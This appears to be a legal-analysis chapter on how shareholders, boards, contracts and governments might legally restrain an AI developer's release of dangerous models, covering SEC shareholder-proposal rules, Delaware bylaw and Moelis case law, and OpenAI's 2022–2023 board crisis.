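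Proposals that asked "whether and how" a company was dealing with an issue did better with SEC staff. For instance, staff refused to let Amazon exclude a request for a report on how it would meet its climate commitments despite the growing energy demands of AI. The proposal was on the ballot at Amazon's May 2025 meeting, although the board opposed it. As Lewis and Foda describe the staff's approach, shareholders could ask whether and how a company would do more about an issue, but could not tell it how much to do.

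By this standard, a proposed moratorium on models above a danger threshold would probably have failed for the same reason as Tesla's moratorium. A request for a report on whether and how the board reviews dangerous models before release would have had a better chance, though it might still have failed. Staff let the retailer Tractor Supply exclude a request for a report on the research and analysis behind its board's decision to change its diversity policies. A request for the directors' reasons for approving a particular model could have met the same objection.

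### The staff withdraw and the courts disagree

On November 17, 2025, the SEC staff announced that they would stop judging most exclusions of shareholder proposals for the coming season. A company still had to notify the SEC if it planned to leave a proposal out. If it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff would send a letter of no objection without checking whether the company was right. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Announces It Will Not Weigh In on Most Company Decisions* quotes the dissent of Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democratic commissioner, who said the policy gave companies "a hall pass to do whatever they want".

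Shareholders could still sue, and they filed six lawsuits in the 2026 season. Three settled, according to Jones Day's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores The Need For Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026). The other three led to rulings within about three weeks of each other, based on the dates in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions*. All three rulings were on preliminary injunctions, which courts decide quickly and before a full trial.

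| Company and court | Request | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb, District of Columbia, March 31, 2026 | Assess whether to recover climate-related insurance losses from those responsible | Chubb could exclude it | Recovering losses is at the core of an insurer's business, and climate change was not the proposal's focus |
| UnitedHealth, District of Columbia, April 15, 2026 | Report on how a decade of acquisitions had affected health care | UnitedHealth could exclude it | The request was broad enough to cover mundane matters, and health policy was not its focus |
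| BJ's Wholesale Club, Massachusetts, April 22, 2026 | Assess the deforestation risks of its private-label brands within a year and summarize the results | BJ's had to include it | The proposal focused on deforestation, a significant social issue |

New York State's pension fund had submitted the proposal to BJ's, which runs membership warehouse stores. In February, BJ's told the SEC's staff that it would exclude the proposal as ordinary business, and the staff replied that they would not object, according to Debevoise's *Court Order Signals New Era for Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). The court still ruled against BJ's, rejecting its argument that private investors cannot sue to enforce Rule 14a-8, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

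On the main issue, the judge preferred Shwartz's approach to the majority's. Under that approach, a proposal that focuses on a significant enough social issue does not have to be separate from the company's daily operations, and may concern the core of its business. Cooley's *Federal Court Enjoins Company From Excluding Shareholder Proposal* adds that the judge did not find the request detailed enough to be micromanagement.

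Jones Day reconciles the three rulings by asking whether each proposal focused on a social issue or merely touched on one. It considers the outcome absurd because BJ's had to hold a vote on a subject only loosely connected with its business, while Chubb and UnitedHealth avoided votes on matters central to theirs. The firm also considers the staff's 2025 guidance circular, because it requires an issue to be significant to the company, but such an issue is likely to be part of the company's ordinary business.

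The criticism that this reasoning is circular has force, and an AI developer would repeat it, since safety testing is significant to the developer precisely because its staff do it every day. But the SEC has said since the 1970s that some decisions central to a business have implications too large to count as ordinary. The reasoning is circular only if a connection with daily business is always enough to exclude a proposal, which Shwartz denied.

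Under these rulings, a carefully drafted proposal has a better chance of reaching a vote. A request for a report on all the effects of a developer's products would resemble the one at UnitedHealth and probably fail. A request to assess the risk that its models could help someone make biological weapons would resemble the one at BJ's, though a court that followed the *Trinity* majority might still let the company exclude it. That Third Circuit ruling binds federal district courts in Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but not those in Massachusetts, Washington or California.

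### Whether a request is a proper subject for a vote

After the staff's withdrawal in November 2025, they would still consider only companies' requests under Rule 14a-8(i)(1), which lets a company exclude a proposal that state law does not treat as a proper subject for shareholders. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested the previous month that this rule might cover nearly all precatory (non-binding) proposals at Delaware companies. A company could argue that such a proposal is not a proper subject if neither Delaware law nor the company's own documents give shareholders a right to vote on it. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Unveils Delaware Law Strategy to 'Depoliticize' Shareholder Meetings* quotes Atkins's prediction that the staff would "honor this position" if the company supported it with a lawyer's opinion.

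The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC, Delaware and the High Stakes for Investors* (2025) replies that no Delaware statute or court decision forbids advisory proposals. The SEC had long accepted them because they leave the board's authority intact. This is the more natural reading of Delaware law, because Section 141(a) prevents shareholders from managing the company, and a request the directors can refuse is not management. Atkins's argument depends on treating the law's silence as a prohibition, though that silence does not give shareholders a clear right to a vote either.

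The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) reports that the staff received no requests under this exception during the 2025–2026 season, so companies did not test the argument with the staff. The statement, issued on August 14, 2026, ended both the exception and the letters saying that the staff did not object.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It now believes that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave it and intrudes on state law. It also argues that a federal rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. If the SEC abolishes the rule, state law and each company's documents will determine whether shareholders can make proposals and whether the company must print them.

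A second change would give management more voting power. A shareholder might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting without having it in the proxy statement. At present, federal rules sometimes prevent the company from using the proxies it has collected to vote on such a proposal. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) explains that the change would let the company use them more widely, unless a shareholder chose to withhold that power. According to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), shareholders would have to tick a box to withhold it, and silence would count as consent. If an investor proposed a vote on AI safety at the meeting, management could therefore vote against it with the shares of people who had never heard of the proposal.

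McRitchie, who opposes the plan, reports that the public comment period closed on November 20 and that the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season. The SEC estimates that abolition would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. The rule remains in force until the final vote, so a company still needs a valid ground to exclude an AI proposal.

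If the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule, requirements could vary widely between states. Texas law could require shareholders to hold as much as $1 million in shares to make a proposal, compared with $2,000 under the SEC's rule, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to eliminate shareholder proposal rule, shift power to states*. Jones Day expects companies to adopt their own bylaws, some of which would let directors decide whether shareholders may vote on a proposal. A board that had just approved a disputed AI model could then block a vote on a proposal criticizing that decision.

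### Binding bylaws and CA v. AFSCME

Shareholders who want to do more than make a request can try to change the bylaws. Section 109 of the Delaware Code lets them amend bylaws by their own vote, whereas a charter amendment must start with the board. Bylaws may deal with the company's business and the directors' powers if they do not conflict with the law or the charter. But section 141(a) gives the board authority over the business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and it does not mention bylaws. If shareholders could make any business decision through a bylaw, the board would have little authority left.

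The Delaware Supreme Court considered this conflict in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008). A union pension fund had proposed a bylaw requiring CA, a software company, to reimburse the reasonable expenses of shareholders who nominated candidates for fewer than half the board seats and got at least one elected. CA wanted to exclude the proposal. Lawyers for the two sides gave the SEC opposite opinions on Delaware law, so the SEC referred the matter to the court. Atkins suggested that the SEC might do the same for precatory proposals.

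The court held that the bylaw was a proper subject for shareholders because it concerned the process of electing directors, even though it would cost the company money. The court explained that bylaws may set the procedures by which a board makes decisions but may not dictate the decisions. It also held that this bylaw would break Delaware law if shareholders adopted it, because directors could not refuse payment when their duties required them to, for example if a shareholder had fought the election for purely personal reasons. An exception for such cases would have solved the problem. In 2009 Delaware's legislature expressly authorized bylaws on reimbursing election expenses, but it did not create a general exception for other bylaws.

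A bylaw on AI releases could require the board to meet, review the safety assessment and vote before the company releases any frontier model. Such a bylaw looks procedural, because the directors remain free to approve or reject each model and only the decision-maker changes. Section 142 already leaves officers' duties to the bylaws or a board resolution, so a bylaw that limits what a chief executive may do alone is not unusual.

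The company could object that how much to delegate is itself a business decision, which the bylaw takes away from the board. It might also object that waiting for a board meeting could harm customers and the company in an emergency, such as when criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model already on sale and the remedy is a new version. An exception for urgent safety fixes would largely answer the second objection. The first is weaker, because any rule that reserves a decision for the board limits delegation to some extent. A Delaware court would probably uphold a carefully drafted bylaw of this kind, though *CA* does not settle the matter.

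Shareholders could go further by changing the board's voting rules, without making the decisions themselves. Section 141(b) allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority for the board to act. In *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld bylaws, adopted by a majority shareholder, that required all directors to attend and to agree unanimously. A requirement that two thirds of the directors approve a dangerous model could therefore go in either the bylaws or the charter.

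A bylaw that forbade the release of any model capable of materially helping someone make a biological weapon would almost certainly fail. It would make a business decision for the directors and bind them even when their duties required a release. Their duties might require one if, for instance, new safeguards had made the model safe to sell or the company faced bankruptcy without it. The shareholders could add an exception for when the directors believed their duties required a release, but the bylaw would then be little stronger than a precatory (non-binding) proposal, and a court might still object that it dictated a business decision. A prohibition would need to be in the charter, which shareholders cannot amend without the directors.

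The company might be able to keep even a valid bylaw on board review off the ballot. The ordinary business exclusion applies to binding proposals as well as advisory ones, and under the *Trinity* majority's test the subject of the bylaw would be its effect on which models the company sold. If the company excluded the bylaw, the shareholders proposing it might have to pay for their own campaign to collect proxies. Most charters also let the board amend the bylaws, so the directors might be able to repeal it, at some risk to their re-election. Where a founder controls most of the votes, other shareholders could not pass the bylaw without the founder's support.

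## The Moelis case: whether a board can be bound by an outsider's veto

A board can withdraw its own resolutions, so a more durable restraint on model releases needs someone outside the board who can enforce it, such as a founder, investor, testing organization or government. But an outsider's veto may take away authority that section 141(a) of the Delaware Code gives the board and that directors are not free to give up. The leading case is *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), in which the founder of an investment bank had a contractual right to approve almost everything the board did.

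### How much authority a board may give away

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, who decided the case in the Court of Chancery, took the test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). In that case, six of a company's ten shareholders could together choose eight directors, a majority of the board, and agreed that the eight would vote as a block. If seven of them agreed, all eight had to vote that way. Otherwise, an arbitrator would decide. The shareholders promised to remove any director who did not comply. The court refused to enforce the arrangement because it removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters. The Delaware Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement on another ground, but judges still use the test.

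Every contract limits a board to some extent, and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted such limits in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). A chief executive's employment contract let him leave with up to $20 million in benefits if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A shareholder argued that the prospect of paying this meant the directors had given up control. The court disagreed, reasoning that a board that decides to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles, and that directors do not abdicate merely by making a choice that is expensive to reverse. But the amount can matter. In 2023 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against Masimo, whose chief executive could collect as much as $1 billion if a third of the board changed.

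Judges have been stricter when a board binds itself to accept someone else's decision. In a 1997 case, a company had given a management firm control of its only asset, a casino. The directors could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would violate their duties. The court let a challenge proceed because the lawyer would in effect make the board's decision. An AI developer that promised to release models only with an outside tester's approval could face the same objection.

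### A founder with eighteen approval rights

Ken Moelis founded the bank in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and his affiliates that required the board to get his written approval before taking eighteen kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, paying dividends, adopting the annual budget, changing the bylaws, and appointing or removing senior officers, including Moelis himself. The company also promised to nominate and recommend enough of his candidates to fill a majority of the board.

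At first the agreement added little to Moelis's power, because he controlled 96.8% of the votes. By the time of the ruling he had about 6.5% of the equity and 40.4% of the votes, but he still had every approval right. The board could not end the agreement on its own.

The company argued that the directors could vote as they pleased and that Moelis could only withhold consent, which he had never done. Laster found the last point more worrying than reassuring, because directors who know that a proposal will fail tend not to make it. In ten years Moelis and his board had apparently never disagreed. "The best deterrents are never used," Laster wrote. Describing the rights as vetoes would not have helped the company either, since a person who can block nearly every decision effectively makes those decisions.

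Laster held that the eighteen rights, taken together, violated section 141(a). He also struck down several of the company's promises about the board, including one to give Moelis's nominees a proportionate share of the seats on every committee. A similar promise at an AI developer would prevent the board from setting up a safety committee without the founder's nominees. Moelis's right to propose candidates for the board survived, because shareholders can nominate directors anyway.

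The ruling left open whether a smaller set of approval rights would be valid, so it does not settle whether a single veto over dangerous models would be. Such a veto would leave the directors in charge of far more than the Moelis agreement did. But Delaware courts had already struck down restrictions on a single subject. In *Quickturn* (1998), for example, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that stopped newly elected directors from removing a takeover defence for six months. At a company that does little but build and sell models, control over releases is at least as substantial as the power to remove a takeover defence.

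### Governance arrangements and commercial contracts

The company's best argument was that if this agreement was invalid, so were thousands of ordinary contracts. A lender may forbid a borrower to pay dividends, and nobody thinks the loan is illegal, even though dividends are also a decision for the board. Laster replied that section 141(a) restricts only contracts that form part of a company's internal governance. Earlier courts had not stated this rule, but he thought it explained their decisions.

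He listed seven features that help distinguish the two kinds of contract, none of them decisive. A governance arrangement usually has a basis in a particular section of the corporate statute, involves insiders such as officers or large shareholders, and regulates how they authorize the company to act. No obvious commercial exchange underlies it, so its restrictions do not protect one. It tends to last indefinitely, and the natural remedy is a court order. A supplier or lender, by contrast, normally wants payment and can accept damages if the company breaks its promise.

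Moelis's agreement had every feature of a governance arrangement. By contrast, if a bank lent an AI developer $5 billion and barred it from releasing untested models until it repaid the loan, the restriction would be commercial, because a disastrous release could leave the developer unable to repay. The same words can therefore be valid in one contract and invalid in another. The Delaware Court of Chancery made this point in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* (2024) about a requirement that founders approve major transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026.

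Laster's ruling restricted how Moelis could obtain his rights much more than which rights he could have. Moelis could have put most of them in the charter when he set up the company. Even in 2024, the board could have given him many of them by issuing a single "golden share", which carries special voting rights.

### The legislature's answer

Within five months, the Delaware General Assembly responded with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024). The act added section 122(18), which lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective shareholders "notwithstanding § 141(a)". In such a contract, the company may restrict its own future actions or agree to get the approval of "one or more persons or bodies" before it acts. It may also promise that it, its directors or others will take or refrain from taking certain actions.

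A company can agree to require approval from people who are not shareholders. A developer could therefore sign a contract with an investor promising not to release a model above a danger threshold until a named testing organization, which would not be a party to the contract, agreed to the release.

Under the section, the company must receive something in return for the contract, and the board sets the minimum. The contract cannot contradict the charter or contain anything that the charter could not lawfully contain. A charter can prohibit these contracts, but a general clause giving the board authority over the business does not prohibit them. Only the company is liable for a breach. The section does not authorize contracts that bind the directors personally or penalize them, so *Abercrombie* still governs those. Contracts that let an officer or agent act for the company also remain subject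 to section 141(a), as in *Grimes* and the casino case.

Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign the contract and when they later decide whether to perform or break it. According to the official synopsis, a court can set the contract aside if, for instance, the directors breached those duties by signing it and the shareholder helped them do so.

The new section did not overturn *CA v. AFSCME*, the 2008 ruling on shareholders' bylaws. So a majority of an AI developer's shareholders probably could not forbid dangerous releases through a bylaw, even though a single shareholder might obtain the same prohibition by contract.

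### The ruling on appeal

Section 122(18) took effect on August 1, 2024, and covered existing contracts but not pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal went ahead under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the company. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the court did not decide whether the approval rights were valid. It held that they were at most voidable. A void provision never has any effect and can be challenged however late, while a voidable one stands unless someone challenges it in time.

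*Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that a provision is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis's company could have used its charter, so the provision was not void. The pension fund had bought its shares in November 2014 but did not sue until March 2023, and the court held that this was too late under laches, a doctrine that bars claims after unreasonable delay. The decision restored the founder's rights. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026) reports that it also spared the company a $6 million legal bill.

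The Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected Laster's distinction between governance and commerce. Section 122(18) has made the distinction much less important for contracts with shareholders. It could still matter for a contract with someone who owns no shares, such as an outside evaluator.

### Four legal forms for a release veto

A company that wanted to give someone a binding veto over model releases could use any of four legal forms.

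| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | Can directors override it if they think their duties require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | Shareholders, through the courts | The board and shareholders together | No, unless the provision has an exception |
| Special class of shares | The holder of those shares | The board and shareholders, normally with the holder's separate consent | No, unless the share terms have an exception |
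| Contract with a shareholder | The shareholder who signed it | The company and that shareholder | The company can break it, but risks damages or a court order |
| Agreement with an evaluator or government | The other party | The company and the other party | As for a shareholder contract, but not if the law itself requires approval |

A veto is safest from legal challenge when it is in the charter, because section 141(a) expressly allows the charter to limit the board. Directors cannot cite their duties to override it, since they never had the authority it withholds. The veto holder does not have to be a director. In 1966 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel break deadlocks on the board. But the restriction must be in the charter itself. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a charter's reference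 to a private agreement was not enough. The main disadvantage is that a charter provision is hard to change. If the charter named a testing organization that later closed, the company might need a shareholder vote before it could release anything.

A special share gives the veto to a holder with a direct interest in enforcing it. If the charter already allows the board to issue preferred stock on terms it chooses, the directors can create the share without a shareholder vote, and its terms become part of the charter. A nonprofit could hold it without investing much money. Anthropic's Class T shares carry the right to elect directors but not to approve individual releases. OpenAI instead relies on a safety committee that can halt a release.

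A company can use a merger to get around such a share. In 1940 the Delaware Supreme Court let a company eliminate preferred shareholders' accumulated dividends through a merger, although it had earlier stopped another company from doing so by amending its charter. Someone drafting a safety veto should therefore also give the holder a vote on mergers.

A veto given to a shareholder by contract binds later boards, but the shareholder can waive it without asking anyone else. Directors who regret the contract have no "Houdini-like powers" to escape it, a phrase Laster quotes from an earlier case. They can have the company break it and accept the consequences. Damages might be a weak deterrent, because an investor whose shares rise after a forbidden launch has lost nothing. To stop the launch, the investor would need to learn of it early enough to get a court order.

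The contract can also include a fiduciary out, a clause that frees the board from the veto when its duties require it to act. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), the company's founders settled a challenge to their approval rights by accepting such a clause. The board may now act without their consent if it reasonably determines that this is necessary to comply with its duties. It must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and they can dispute its decision in court. At an AI developer, a similar clause would allow an urgent security fix when the veto holder could not be reached. It would also give directors under commercial pressure an argument for launching without the veto holder's consent.

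An agreement with an outside evaluator is the most uncertain form. If the evaluator owns no shares, section 122(18) does not apply, and the company must rely on its general power to make contracts. Testing models for a fee looks commercial, but a veto would not protect that fee, and the board would be accepting someone else's decision in advance, as the board did in the casino case. The company could reduce the risk by putting the evaluator's approval into a contract with an investor, or into a loan or insurance policy whose provider would lose money if a release went wrong. Enforcement would also be weak, since the evaluator would have little financial loss to claim if the company ignored its veto. If management has authority to sign such contracts, it may also be able to renegotiate them without asking the board.

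A government can likewise make testing a condition of buying a company's models. Section 122(12) lets a company do any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority", though it does not mention vetoes. If the agreement is only a contract, the directors can break it at the company's expense. But if a statute requires official approval, they may not knowingly release the model without it, even if they believe releasing it is best for the company, and nobody at the company can amend the requirement.

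### Whether boards should be able to commit themselves

Critics of governance contracts object that such contracts let directors sign away judgment that later boards will need. The law professor Jill Fisch, whom Laster cites, argued before the 2024 amendment that these restrictions belong in the charter, where investors can see them and courts and legislators can set limits. Anyone can read a charter, but a private company's contract with an investor may stay secret. Laster added that companies often invoke section 141(a) to defeat bylaws proposed by ordinary shareholders, and he thought it would be inconsistent to let them avoid it for a favoured investor.

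Defenders reply that investors need promises they can rely on. In *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), a company promised the buyer of a large block of its shares that it would issue no more stock for five years without the buyer's consent. The Court of Chancery reasoned that buyers might pay more for such protection, which benefits the company, and that directors could not manage without the power to make "credible commitments". If directors abused that power, courts could hold them to their fiduciary duties. Laster regarded the decision as an outlier, but the legislature has since moved much closer to the position taken in *Sample*.

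The defenders' argument is particularly strong for safety promises. These promises matter most just after a rival has launched a better model, because that is when a developer is most tempted to drop a precaution. A promise that the board can withdraw at will gives the least protection then. Someone who invested in a company because of its safety commitments would reasonably want them to bind the next board too.

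But section 122(18) is just as useful to an investor who wants speed. It lets a company promise to take an action or refrain from one, so a large investor could demand a fixed release date for a model, or a veto over any delay. If tests then revealed a serious danger, the directors could still hold the model back, but the company might have to pay damages. Under the synopsis, the main safeguard against such a contract is the directors' fiduciary duties, which give them wide discretion when they sign it. A charter clause barring contracts that limit the board's power to delay a release would protect more reliably.

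## OpenAI in 2022 and 2023: a launch without the board and the dismissal of its chief executive

Unlike Moelis's board, which had signed away most of its authority, OpenAI's directors in 2022 had kept all of theirs. No investor could outvote or remove them, and they owed their duties to a mission rather than to anyone's profits. Yet they learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it had happened, and when they dismissed the chief executive a year later, they had to take him back within four days.

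### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. OpenAI (2019) explained that the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the mission ahead of their financial stakes. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they invested, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

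A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors have the usual duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the charity's purposes, as the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Typically, only a director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. OpenAI's investors therefore could not bring derivative suits against the nonprofit's directors like those that shareholders brought against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing.

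By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who also worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, the bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove board members, so the directors were accountable only to one another.

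### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Much of the evidence about what the directors knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival AI developer, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich its insiders. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

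Witnesses testified under oath about how OpenAI's management had treated its board, but the trial ended without a ruling on whose account was right. On May 18 an advisory jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

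Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. According to a slightly different Business Insider account, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first became aware of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Management did not tell her in either version. She said she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things."

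Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about a release on that scale without the board being told. She is very unlikely to have meant Altman, and the other two executives on the board presumably knew about the launch, so the complaint is that management did not tell the outside directors. Her testimony should be treated with caution because she has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies. But McCauley also said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

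OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about similar criticisms that Toner had made on a podcast. DW reports that at the trial Altman defended his honesty in general terms, telling Musk's lawyer, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Management's best argument is that ChatGPT did not look like a momentous product before its launch. OpenAI presented it as a free research preview and based it on a family of models that outside developers could already use. Under the reasoning in the Disney case, Altman could probably launch it without asking or telling the board. But there was a strong case that he should have told the directors anyway, since they oversaw a charity devoted to safe AI.

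### GPT-4 in India and the skipped reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had created a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Despite its name, this was an internal review body and not part of the board of directors.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Toner also testified that she learned of a Microsoft release that the Deployment Safety Board had not approved. TechCrunch calls the incident one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

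The defence is right that Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed the model, and that Campbell herself said it did not present a huge risk. She wanted the company to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful. It is less clear whether Altman concealed the test. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that he did not disclose it, but also that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, without making clear which ones. A veto over releases has to bind every company that holds a copy of the model, because even a perfectly run review at OpenAI would not have been enough to stop Microsoft from releasing its own copy to users.

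OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that the model launched without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman's statement was false and put the allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. OpenAI called three experts of its own to rebut his testimony, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

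If Altman did mislead the directors about the review, that was worse than his silence about ChatGPT. Directors can still ask about what they have not been told, but they have little reason to look further once they hear that no review is necessary.

### November 17 to 21, 2023

The dismissal began with complaints from inside management. According to Quartz (2026), Sutskever approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman and later testified that he had gathered evidence of what he described as a pattern of deception. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also complained, though not about safety. She said Altman created chaos by telling different people different things.

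Relations between Altman and Toner were also getting worse. In October Toner had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told her he was worried about its contents while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They were four of the six directors, the smallest possible majority. They told Altman of his dismissal on a video call and announced publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with the board. Altman testified that he warned them a blog post announcing the decision would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). He called the dismissal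 an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification.

They did not legally need to give him more. Choosing and dismissing the chief executive is one of a board's central powers, and Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board may properly use it when the chief executive is not advancing the mission. Microsoft had agreed that January to invest $10 billion, but it had no seat on the board and no right to block the decision.

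According to McCauley, the directors heard reports over the weekend that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, wanted Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

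On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging for them to sell shares to investors in a tender offer.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

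None of those who forced this reversal had legal power over the board. Employees could resign and Microsoft could hire them, but the directors could still have refused to give in. The directors might then have controlled a company with few staff and no willing investors. *Amoral Drift* describes the employees and Microsoft as "superstakeholders", groups with a large stake in future profits. On this view, OpenAI protected its directors from shareholders but not from the groups whose work and computers it could not replace.

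That explains the outcome well, but money was probably not everyone's only motive. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. The directors had given staff almost no evidence for a drastic decision, and some employees might have accepted it if they had seen more, though it is impossible to tell how many.

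### What the outside review found

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

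WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately explained its reasons in its public statement, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders, and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Taylor told reporters that the firm had also concluded that the directors acted in good faith.

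The new directors owed their positions to the deal that brought Altman back. They chose to publish only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But on the main point, the old directors' testimony largely supports the summary. Toner said no single act had led to the dismissal. She cited Altman's lack of candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and the executives' complaints about him.

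The launches were still relevant, because the directors could be troubled by how they had heard about ChatGPT and the model in India without thinking either was dangerous. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The board's main job was to oversee the business, and it could not do that without reliable information from the person running it.

### Why dismissal was a poor substitute for a veto

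The board controlled the subsidiary, so it could in principle have ordered Altman to hold ChatGPT back. But no known bylaw or resolution required management to bring launches to the directors, so the board never had the chance to intervene.

Dismissing the chief executive was also a far riskier way to exercise control than holding back a release. A company that delays one model by a month loses some revenue and annoys the people who built it, but the delay would rarely make most of its employees threaten to leave. Dismissing a popular chief executive put the whole company at risk, which directors will hesitate to do. By the time OpenAI's directors acted, ChatGPT had been available for almost a year and GPT-4 Turbo was already out, and removing Altman withdrew neither of them. It may also have made the threat of removal less credible, since any later chief executive knows that Altman was reinstated.

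Even with a formal veto, the directors might have faced the same pressure from Microsoft and the staff if they had blocked a product worth billions of dollars. McCauley concluded that companies' own governance was not enough and that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. She called it "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive when the public good is at stake.

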